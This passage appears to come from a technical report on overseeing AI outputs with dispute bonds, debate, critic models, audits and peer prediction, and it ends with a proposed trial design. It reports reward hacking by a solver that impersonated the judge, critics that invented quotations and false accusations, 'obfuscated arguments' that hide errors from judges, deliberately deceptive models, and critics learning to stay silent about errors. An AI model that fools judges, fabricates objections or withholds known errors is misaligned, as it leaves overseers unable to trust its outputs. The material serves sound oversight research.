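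Mueller-Frank and Xiong found that voting in sequence avoids both problems. Reporters vote in a fixed order and see all earlier votes. Their votes have nearly equal weight, with small differences to prevent ties. Each reporter earns a coin if their vote matches the result. Suppose there are three reporters, and the coin is worth 10 if the result is true and 6 if it is false.

If the first reporter lies, the second can still vote for the truth. The third then decides the result, and votes for the truth because a coin worth 10 is better than one worth 6. Knowing this, the second reporter votes for the truth, and the first has no reason to lie. But if the first two both lied, the third would lie too, since 6 is better than nothing, and the result would be false.

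For trained reporters, the last vote would be easy and the first harder, because the first voter has to predict the other two. Reporters may also copy another's confident mistake. In Kota's test of panels that settle bets, letting models read each other's reasoning lowered their accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover that problem, because it assumes reporters are already nearly certain of the truth.

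The doubling ladder differs from all of these games because its players choose when to act, the stakes rise, and an outside judge may settle the dispute. The theorem about dictators doesn't cover the token holders' fork either. It assumes that every coin has the same price after a false result, while a fork is supposed to leave tokens that backed the truth worth more than tokens that backed a lie. The value of letting later players see what earlier ones did does carry over.

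### How people played challenge games

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the buyer's and seller's game in the laboratory. The good was worth 70 or 20, the honest prices were 35 and 10 respectively, and the fine was 25. Even when both sides knew the value exactly, buyers of the good worth 70 lied more than 30% of the time.

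The sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and less than 5% of truthful announcements, so they were not to blame. Buyers also handled the final step well, accepting the offer more than 90% of the time after a lie and always refusing it after telling the truth. But many buyers feared that a seller would challenge an honest announcement and they would have to pay the fine. Most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, thought lying would earn them more.

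When the players' information about the good was wrong 5% or 10% of the time, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and didn't fall with experience. Lying was as common at a 1% error rate as at 5%. When the researchers barred sellers from challenging a high announcement, lying fell sharply among players with perfect information but remained common among those with imperfect information.

In this game, an honest buyer paid the fine even after an unjustified challenge. With dispute bonds, a proposer whose true answer survives a dispute gets the stake back and may earn a profit. An honest proposer therefore needn't fear every mistaken challenger, but still has to trust the final judge.

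Failure to challenge was the main problem in another experiment. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) let buyers understate a good's value by a small amount. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies because they expected buyers to refuse the offer that followed a challenge, even though refusing would cost both sides money. Buyers did refuse about 80% of the time.

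The buyers seem to have been retaliating. *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) compares what a refusal costs the buyer with what it costs the seller. Retaliation costs the buyer less when the lie is smaller. With the prices from the 2018 experiment, a buyer who lied about a good worth 70 gives up 45 by refusing and costs the seller 75, so the buyer gives up 60 cents for each dollar the seller loses. If the good were worth only 30, the buyer would give up 5, or about 7 cents for each dollar the seller loses.

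Lower fines didn't solve the problem in the 2014 paper. With them, only 34.5% of announcements were truthful, and buyers still refused 65% of offers after small lies. When the players could drop the mechanism, only 36% of pairs kept it.

Redesigned games have worked better. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report high rates of truth-telling with a version that gives sellers a grievance exactly when they ought to challenge, so that the wish to retaliate encourages truth-telling. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, designed a two-stage game with simultaneous reports that in theory still works when players have small doubts. In their experiments, it produced more truth-telling than several earlier designs, whether or not the players had complete information,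 and people were willing to use it when given the choice.

Revenge should be less of a problem with dispute bonds. A liar who wants to punish a challenger has to post a bond twice as large, and the challenger loses nothing if somebody overturns the liar's counter-challenge. The number of rounds is a bigger concern. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Sefton and Yavas (1996) in which games with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4, even though only the longer games gave players the right incentives in theory. A dominant strategy is also not enough by itself, because people often fail to play one, including in auctions where bidding an item's true value is always best (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024).

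### What models know about each other

Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with language models, but the best bid didn't depend on the opponents, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can predict what another player will do. The 2018 laboratory results suggest that this skill is the one to worry about, because the buyers understood their own final move and still misjudged the sellers.

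A developer can give models better grounds for relying on each other than strangers usually have. It can, for instance, publish each challenger's policy, such as disputing any answer the challenger thinks is at least 75% likely to be false. But a trained challenger may not follow its published policy, so other players also need to see its record. A dishonest proposer can also use the published policy to work out how much doubt its answer can raise without being disputed.

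Locked funds are more convincing than a policy. The developer could lock 6,820 in a contract that automatically posts every bond needed to defend a particular critic's disputes. Other players could then check the balance and the code instead of guessing whether the critic would back down. They would still have to trust the critic's judgment about which answers are false.

A model can estimate what a copy with identical weights will do from what it would do itself, provided it knows what the copy has seen. A copy with a different prompt, or with tokens on a different answer, may choose differently. Being able to predict a copy also doesn't make the copy act, since a model that would stay silent in its copy's place will correctly expect the copy to stay silent.

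Models that train against each other can learn how often the others act without having to reason about each other's beliefs. This may be the most practical substitute for common knowledge, but what they learn depends on how the others behaved during training. If a developer later replaces one critic with a more cautious version, the remaining critics may still rely on it to act as often as the old one did.

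### How training can settle on silence

Suppose the proposer puts 10 on a false answer, critic A can post 20 against it, and the proposer always answers with 40. Critic B can then post 80, which brings in a reliable judge. A gains 8 if B acts and loses 20 if B doesn't. B gains 32 whenever it acts. The theorem predicts that both will dispute.

Early in training, suppose each critic disputes half the time it gets the chance. A's average reward for disputing is then

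0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 20 = −6

so training makes A less willing to dispute. B's disputes always pay, so training makes B more willing, but B gets to choose only after A has acted. The outcome depends on which critic learns faster. If B's rate passes 71% while A is still disputing often enough to learn from it, A's disputes start to pay and both critics learn to act. If A stops first, B never reaches the round in which it could learn.

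As a result, both critics stay silent without any need to collude, even though neither gains from the false answer. Given how B behaves, A correctly expects to lose by disputing, and B has had too little practice to learn to do better. The proposer learns that false answers go unchallenged. This silence is an equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because B would gain by disputing if play reached its round. Backward induction would rule it out, but ordinary training provides no data from rounds that play never reaches.

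Sharing weights could make this worse. If A and B are copies, the losses that train A not to challenge in round one may also train B not to challenge in round three, even though B should challenge then.

A designer can deal with this by training in the same order as the proof. Some training games should begin in the last round with a false answer already standing, so that B learns that disputing it earns a reward. Once B disputes reliably, the designer can add games that begin a round earlier, and so on back to the first. Critics also need games in which the standing answer is true, or they will learn to dispute everything.

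The designer should keep some of these late-round games in training after the critics have learned to dispute. Once proposers learn to tell the truth, disputes become rare in ordinary play, and further training could weaken the critics' ability to dispute. A critic with enough money to post every bond on the ladder adds further protection, since it can profit from a correct dispute even when every other critic has learned to stay silent.

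## Whether trained debaters and critics know what to dispute

Training can make a critic willing to dispute false answers, but unlike the players in the 2019 proof, the critic still has to find the error. It must then convince a judge that may understand the subject less well.

Finding an error and proving it to a judge are separate skills. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic on solutions to maths problems, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting a weaker model, acting as judge, to reach the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. A dispute bond pays according to the verdict, so a critic can lose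 its bond even when it is right about the answer.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated-arguments problem, which had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake.

In their simplest example, a liar says that 8,051 is prime because it has no factors from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. Checking those ranges would be enough, since a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root. The claim about 61 to 89 is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, which anyone with a calculator can confirm.

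Now suppose the number has 617 digits. A standard test can quickly show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The challenger then knows that one of the liar's claims is false, but can only find out which one by locating a factor, and that is extremely hard for a number this long. The liar doesn't know where the factor is either. If the challenger picks a range at random, the liar splits it into smaller ranges, and the challenger has to guess again.

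Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several plausible false claims that together can support almost anything.

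A challenger can know that an answer is false and still be unable to profit from disputing it. Suppose a model defends a false answer with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the final judge has time to check one step. A critic knows from a separate test that the answer is false, but not where the argument fails. If it picks a step at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, so it will almost certainly lose its bond. If winning earns a 40% return on the bond, the critic can expect to profit only if the judge checks at least 715 randomly chosen steps. If 50 of the steps were wrong, 25 checks would be enough. The problem is therefore worst for arguments that a single mistake can invalidate.

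The judge can't take the critic's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge would see one model call the argument sound and another call it flawed, and almost every step the judge checked would be right. Honest arguments can also be very long. In two of the physics examples, about 30 statements covered less than half of the honest argument.

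If critics learn that such arguments survive disputes, they will stop disputing them, and proposers will have a reason to write more of them.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debater write out every step in a form that a person can judge. The opponent looks through the steps and points to a wrong one, so the judge doesn't need to read the rest. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest model needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. For a contract written by a model, a person might need to read only a few sentences.

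This defeats the liar in the prime-number example, who would need a separate step for every possible factor and could never write them all down. The paper also extends its results to people whose judgments vary from one occasion to the next, and the main theorem for that case was checked in Lean.

The drawback is that a model submitting a large program would have to write a long explanation of how and why every part works, detailed enough to answer any reasonable objection in advance. A designer could wait until somebody posts a bond before asking for this explanation, but the critic would then have to read all of it before the next round closed. A follow-up, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols of this kind in which a single model proves its answer without an opponent.

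### Rewarding an honest estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by changing the opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to find the mistake, only to give sensible odds on where it might be. The prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob, play as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
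2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. If these estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the bottom, a person judges a simple claim, and Alice gains if Bob's last estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted.

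If Alice splits the 1,000-step argument into ten parts, Bob knows that one part contains the mistake but not which, so he gives each part a 90% chance of being correct. Alice doesn't know either, so the part she picks is probably correct, and Bob's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points. When she splits that part into ten, he gives each piece a 99% chance and is probably off by one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains little by hiding a mistake that she can't locate.

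Even when Alice is honest, Bob can attack her true answer by slightly lowering his estimate of every subclaim. The protocol therefore needs her argument to be stable, which is measured by ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority. Choosing those two at random gives each of the eight studies a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has ten steps that must all be correct, choosing one at random to be wrong gives each step a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion again fails every time, so ρ is 10.

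Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about an argument with d levels of subclaims:

- If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computation than she does, but not vastly more.

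With three levels and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about 1/512. With a ρ of 10, the figures are 1/10,000 and 1/20,000. Training would need a huge number of debates to detect that difference. The bound on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round.

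In a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply, Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly. This result concerns her incentives on average and doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate. It also requires nearly all questions to have stable arguments that Alice can complete. When the only argument for a true answer is unstable, Bob wins, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer mistake. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which are rarely stable. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

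The doubling ladder has no move like Bob's. A challenger can stake on "false", but not on the view that each step is 99.9% likely to be right and the whole argument still fails. A designer who expects long, fragile arguments would need to add such a move, and Williams and Peterson's theorem would not apply to the new game.

There is little evidence yet that models can learn Bob's role. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both parts on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the larger ones' estimates remained erratic. The provers barely changed, and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. They may be right, but models this small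 struggled to break down an argument at all, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. The experiment also didn't test hidden mistakes.

### What happened when models debated

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment provides better evidence about training. One model learned to solve maths problems and, as a critic, to argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic's reward was the rest.

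In runs without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

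But the critic didn't become more honest. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, when it also picked at ambiguous wording in the problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned no reward for doing so, and it learned to follow the reward over the instructions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early runs with no limit on how much it could write, it won almost every debate by writing at great length.

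Dispute bonds would remove part of this incentive, because a critic could stay silent instead of attacking a correct answer. It isn't clear that the solver would still benefit. In preliminary runs where the debate could end in a draw, the solver did no better than without a critic.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a critic whose role was closer to a challenger's. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, the critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The models had no training for these roles. Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

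The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, when the judge heard only the proposer, it worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the two sides instead. Such a judge could easily rule against a critic with a sound objection, and the critic would then lose its bond.

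Almost all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A doubling ladder lets each side raise the stakes several times, but the rounds after the first objection may add little new argument. Kenton and colleagues did find that a reply from the solver helped when the judge was especially weak.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge favored reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. The critics had no private space to reason, so they often listed several false errors before reaching a real one, which made the judge less likely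 to accept the real one. A challenger should therefore check the answer before it posts a bond, and present only the objection it is prepared to defend.

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do, though not enough for dispute bonds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single model argue for one answer didn't help. Among weaker models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

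If the final judge were right 57.6% of the time, a challenger who knew the truth would still lose 0.19 per unit staked on average. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which would reduce the average loss to 0.09. The conditions were deliberately hard, and a panel of experts should do better.

Earlier experiments suggest that the results may be mixed partly because critics are most useful when they give the judge new evidence, such as an input that makes a program leak a password. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate helped judges who could not see the passage the debaters were arguing about. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reported gains, on reading questions where each debater had to defend an assigned answer. *On scalable oversight with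 weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

### Overconfident challengers

A critic decides whether to post a bond from its own estimate of its chances. Suppose it says it is 80% sure of winning but wins only 60% of such disputes. At a 40% return, it expects to gain 0.12 per unit staked. Its actual average is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16

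Over 100 disputes with bonds of 20, it loses 320 when it expected to gain 240.

Debating seems to encourage overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after every speech. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches, already above the 71% needed to justify posting a bond, and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. If both had posted equal bonds, the winner would have gained 40% of its bond and the loser would have lost its entire bond.

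Models were overconfident even when they debated copies of themselves. Their confidence in winning rose from 64.1% at the start to 75.2% at the end. When the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% on average but still rose to 57.1%. A designer can therefore help limit this overconfidence by telling a critic how often it has won similar disputes and asking for its confidence before it starts to argue.

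The models date from early 2025 or before, and policy questions have no correct answer, so the figures don't show how well a current critic judges a piece of code. The college debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's comparison were also overconfident, with average confidence of 65%, but their estimates varied much more than the models'. If models are overconfident in the same way every time, their confidence is easier to correct. For example, a designer who finds that a critic has a 72% chance of winning when it is "90% sure" can let it dispute only when it is at least 90% sure.

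That correction needs a record of past disputes and will go out of date as training changes the critic. A dispute's outcome also depends on the judge, whose confidence may be unreliable. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge, while people were not.

### Errors found and errors invented

Critic models have had a similar problem since their early days. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques on whether they caught the inserted bug and whether they raised trivial or nonexistent problems. Longer critiques caught more bugs but were also more likely to include invented ones.

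OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a check on AI-written code. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI favoured precision over recall, preferring to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms. Developers stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

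That percentage doesn't measure how often the reviewer was right, because an author may ignore a real but minor bug or accept a harmless suggestion to save time. But if it were the reviewer's success rate in disputes, the reviewer would lose 0.26 per unit staked on average. A comment can be useful to a programmer even when it is far too uncertain to justify a bond.

Training affects what kind of mistakes a critic makes. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested had not been trained to win debates, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues' critic was rewarded for defeating the solver, and it learned to find fault with nearly everything. Dispute bonds have the opposite effect, making a critic less likely to object.

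Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and two critics check all of them. Every bond is the same size, the return is 40%, and the judge is always right.

| | Looser critic | Stricter critic |
|---|---|---|
| False answers disputed | 60 | 40 |
| True answers disputed | 45 | 9 |
| Disputes won | 57% | 82% |
| Profit, in bonds | −21 | +7 |
| False answers left standing | 40 | 60 |

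The looser critic finds 50% more errors than the stricter one, but it loses money. To break even while catching 60 errors, it could dispute at most 24 true answers. If both critics are the same model with different confidence thresholds, lowering the threshold adds 56 disputes, of which the model wins only 20. Training with bonds would teach the model to drop those disputes, and 20 more false answers would go undisputed.

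An overseer might well prefer the looser critic. If a missed error counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the looser critic's mistakes total 445 and the stricter critic's total 609. Raising the return would not keep the looser critic from losing money, because it needs a 75% return to break even and a doubling ladder allows at most 50%. A better option is to let critics report their less certain suspicions without a stake and have reviewers look into the most serious ones. Bonds would then apply only to objections strong enough to overturn an answer.

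The trade-off gets worse as the proposer improves. If the stricter critic keeps disputing 40% of false answers and 1% of true ones, it loses money once fewer than about 5.9% of answers are false, even if checking costs it nothing. It then has to become even stricter or get better at telling true answers from false ones.

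## Designing and testing a trial on AI outputs

A laboratory may not need dispute bonds. On a blockchain, nobody can fine a stranger who lies, so the rules have to collect a stake first. Strangers can also decline to take part, so Williams and Peterson had to prove separately that honest participants don't lose by joining. A laboratory can subtract reward from its own models for any reason, including failure to report an error, and the models can't opt out. It should check whether a simpler mechanism would work before it builds a system of escalating bonds.

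### Audits, bounties and peer prediction

In a random audit, the judge checks a small share of answers, whether or not anyone has objected to them. Before the audit, a critic states how likely each answer is to be false. If the judge checks an answer, the critic loses reward under a proper scoring rule, a formula that makes its average loss smallest when it states what it believes. Under the quadratic rule, the loss is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. A critic that is 70% sure an answer is false, and says so, loses 0.09 if the answer is false and 0.49 if it is true.

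| Stated probability | Charge if the answer is false | Charge if it is true | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

With dispute bonds at a 40% return, the same critic would stay silent because it would need to be 71% sure before disputing, and the overseer would never learn of its doubt. The judge can also audit suspicious answers more often, as long as the laboratory divides each charge by the chance of that audit. The charge would double for an answer with a 50% chance of an audit and be multiplied by 20 for one with a 5% chance. This keeps the average charge the same, so a critic gains nothing by misreporting its estimate to influence which answers the judge audits.

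The rule needs a correction when a proposer rates its own answers, because a proposer that knowingly gives a wrong answer and reports that it is wrong incurs no penalty. Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this. A proposer that truthfully reports a chance p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with its accuracy.

Audits train a model to behave better on average, but false answers outside the sample go uncorrected. However, audits also let the judge see answers that no critic doubted, which never happens under dispute bonds.

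Fixed bounties are closer to bonds. The laboratory pays a critic v for each confirmed error and fines it f for each false alarm, so an objection is profitable on average when the critic's probability of being right is above f/(v + f). A bounty of 10 and a fine of 1 put that threshold at 9%, while a doubling ladder that funds itself can't go below 67%. In the earlier example, the looser critic found 60 errors and raised 45 false alarms, while the stricter one found 40 and raised 9. Bonds made the looser critic lose money. With this bounty it earns 555 and the stricter one earns 391, which suits an overseer who worries most about missed errors. But the judge has to hear 105 objections from the looser critic, compared with 49 from the stricter one.

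Peer prediction works without a judge by rewarding reporters for answers that help predict what other reporters will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. An "expert" model estimates how likely one model was to give the answer it gave, then estimates again after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new estimate minus the logarithm of the old one. If the estimate rises from 40% to 80%, the score is 0.69, and if it falls from 40% to 20%, the score is -0.69. Predictable agreement scores almost nothing, because an estimate that starts at 99% can hardly rise.

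Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then tried to undo the damage without correct answers. They used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of a model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and retrained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Direct grading by a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In other tests, model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Peer prediction takes more computing than a model judge (20 to 80 GPU hours for about 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30), but no human expert's time.

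These are strong results for a method with no access to the truth, but only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover a model that deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. They show that no equilibrium has a higher reward than honesty, but a dishonest one could have the same reward. If every reporter swapped "safe" and "unsafe", and the expert expected the swap, their answers would predict each other as well as before. A mistake that all the models share can also score as well as the truth.

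An earlier oracle design, proposed in *Upshot One* (Emmons and Peluso, 2020), used peer prediction instead of escalating bonds. It scored random committees of three staked participants. The three must have answered at least twice as many similar questions as there are possible answers, so six if the choices are Yes, No and Invalid. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy under the scoring rule, but token holders could still fork as a last resort after an attack or a real disagreement. A laboratory with thousands of similar outputs could easily form large enough batches of questions, but it would still need audits to find out whether the committee's answers were true.

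### When a ladder saves the judge's time

Suppose critics dispute 300 answers in a week and an expert charges $200 to rule on one. Hearing every dispute would cost $60,000. With a ladder, suppose that one dispute in ten reaches the expert and that the extra rounds cost $6 of computing per dispute. The total is then

30 × $200 + 300 × $6 = $7,800

An audit lottery needs no ladder of escalating bonds. Each critic can dispute an answer once, and the laboratory picks 30 of the 300 disputes at random for the expert to judge, which costs $6,000. The usual payoffs, 8 for winning and −20 for losing, apply only to those 30. Critics still need to be 71% sure, because the draw shrinks their expected gains and losses in the same proportion. If critics have to spend time or money on checking, the laboratory can multiply both payoffs by ten to offset the one-in-ten chance of being picked.

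The lottery leaves 270 disputes without a ruling. That doesn't matter in training, where nobody uses the answers. In ordinary work, the laboratory would have to discard those answers or ask for new ones. The ladder costs $1,800 more than the lottery, so it is cheaper overall only if discarding or replacing an answer costs more than $6.67 ($1,800 divided by 270). If a quarter of disputes reached the expert, the ladder would cost $16,800 and the break-even figure would rise to $40.

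A lottery is therefore the better default for training. It also lets the laboratory choose how many rulings are needed, which in a ladder depends on how often the players escalate to the judge. A ladder makes sense when discarding disputed answers would be a serious loss and both sides can predict the judge well enough to settle most disputes early. An example might be a coding agent that can't start its next task until somebody accepts the last one, when the panel overseeing it takes a week to rule.

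### Setting up the trial

A trial should compare the ladder with an audit lottery that uses the same number of rulings. If the ladder does no better, the laboratory can drop it.

1. **Collect questions with hidden answers.** Programs with secret tests are cheap to grade, but tests miss some faults. Errors that people have already caught in the model's own work are realistic but scarce. Planted errors are plentiful but may look planted. A reasonable mix is 1,000 true answers, 250 planted errors, 250 real ones and 100 questions whose right answer is Invalid. With 250 errors of one kind, the measured share that critics miss is accurate to about five percentage points if the true share is 20%. A proposer that is wrong 2% of the time would have to answer 12,500 questions to supply that many. The laboratory should keep at least one kind of error out of training, to see whether critics can recognise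 something new.

2. **Choose the final judge, and run the trial twice.** In one run, the answer key settles every dispute. In the other, the judge that the laboratory plans to use does so without seeing the key. If the game fails even with the key, the fault lies with the players or the rules. If it fails only with the real judge, better critics won't fix it. Before training anything, the laboratory should check that the judge is right in more than 71% of disputes about each kind of question.

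3. **Set the bonds.** A first stake of 10, doubling bonds and a 40% return are a sensible start. A 30% return makes staged disputes more expensive, but critics then need to be 77% sure. The judge can step in at a bond of 80 at first, so that models have few moves to predict, and at 640 once they play the short game well.

4. **Choose the challengers.** Copies of the proposer are cheap but share its blind spots, so at least one critic should come from another developer. One critic needs 420 tokens, enough to answer a liar all the way to a bond of 640. The laboratory should also add a simple program that holds the answer key and disputes every false answer in the last moments of a round. Other critics then have time to act first, and the laboratory can later switch the program off.

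5. **Fix the rewards.** Each critic's reward should come only from its own bonds, with losses counted in full and every reward divided by the same constant. Proposers need a reason to lie, or the trial can't show that disputes deter them. The laboratory could pay some of them 5 whenever a false answer becomes final. Since a proposer loses 10 when somebody overturns its answer, lying pays only if fewer than a third of its lies are overturned.

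6. **Train, freeze the models and measure.** Training should start with last-round disputes and work backwards. The laboratory should repeat it from at least five random starting points, because whether critics learn to act or to stay silent can depend on which of them learns faster. It should then measure the frozen models on questions they haven't seen.

About a third of the answers with a definite verdict in the step 1 mix are false, and critics may learn to expect that rate. Suppose a critic finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a false answer as in a true one. The probability of an error is then 83% if a third of answers are false, but only 17% if 2% are false. A critic that kept assuming the trial's error rate in ordinary work would dispute far too many answers, so the last stage of training should use a realistic share of false answers.

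### What to measure

A single accuracy figure can't show which assumption failed, so each row below tests one assumption. The laboratory should set the limits before it sees any results.

| Measurement | How to take it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| False answers left undisputed | Count the hidden false answers that nobody challenges | The share is no lower than with the audit lottery |
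| True answers disputed | Count how many of their disputes critics win against the answer key | Critics win 71% or less |
| Disputes by models that backed the falsehood | Put a critic's tokens on a false answer, then show it proof of the error | It disputes at least 10 points less often than a critic with no tokens |
| Removal of a known challenger | Switch off the program that holds the answer key, without notice | At least 10 points more false answers stand than with critics that never had its help |
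| Behaviour as bonds grow | Offer the same dispute at bonds of 20, 80 and 320 to critics with no earlier stake | The rate of disputing changes by at least 10 points |

With 250 questions on each side of a comparison, chance alone seldom produces a gap of 10 points.

A failure in the third row needs a follow-up. A model with a stake worth half the bond on the false answer does better by staying silent unless it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that somebody else will dispute. The laboratory can repeat the test twice, telling the model first that others dispute such answers 20% of the time, then 80%. If the model disputes only at 80%, it understands the game, and the problem is that it can't rely on others to dispute. If it stays silent both times, it is protecting its stake even when disputing would leave it better off.

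Switching off the known challenger tests whether critics with nothing at stake also rely on it. The laboratory should run the test once with frozen proposers and once with proposers that continue to train, since proposers may need time to learn that nobody is checking their outputs. A sudden rise in undisputed errors with frozen proposers means the other critics had already stopped checking.

In the last row, the likely cause depends on how critics' challenges change as bonds grow. If they challenge fewer false answers, they may be cautious or short of tokens. If they challenge more true answers, the most likely cause is a cap on losses somewhere in the training software. Critics who already have a stake from earlier need a separate test, because they need less confidence to continue.

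### Why critics might be silent

A low dispute rate is a good sign if the proposer has learned to tell the truth. But the same rate can occur if critics are missing the same errors, or if each has learned that challenging an answer is unprofitable because the others won't follow.

When no critic disputes an answer, the answer may be honest, the critics may have missed an error, or they may have noticed it and stayed silent. The laboratory can rule out the first explanation by planting answers it knows are false. To distinguish between the other two, it can privately ask each critic how likely the answer is to be false, and score the reply with the quadratic rule. The critic risks no bond by replying, and its reward doesn't depend on anyone else.

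| Test | Honest proposer | Shared blindness | Convention of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of undisputed answers | Almost all true | Some false | Some false |
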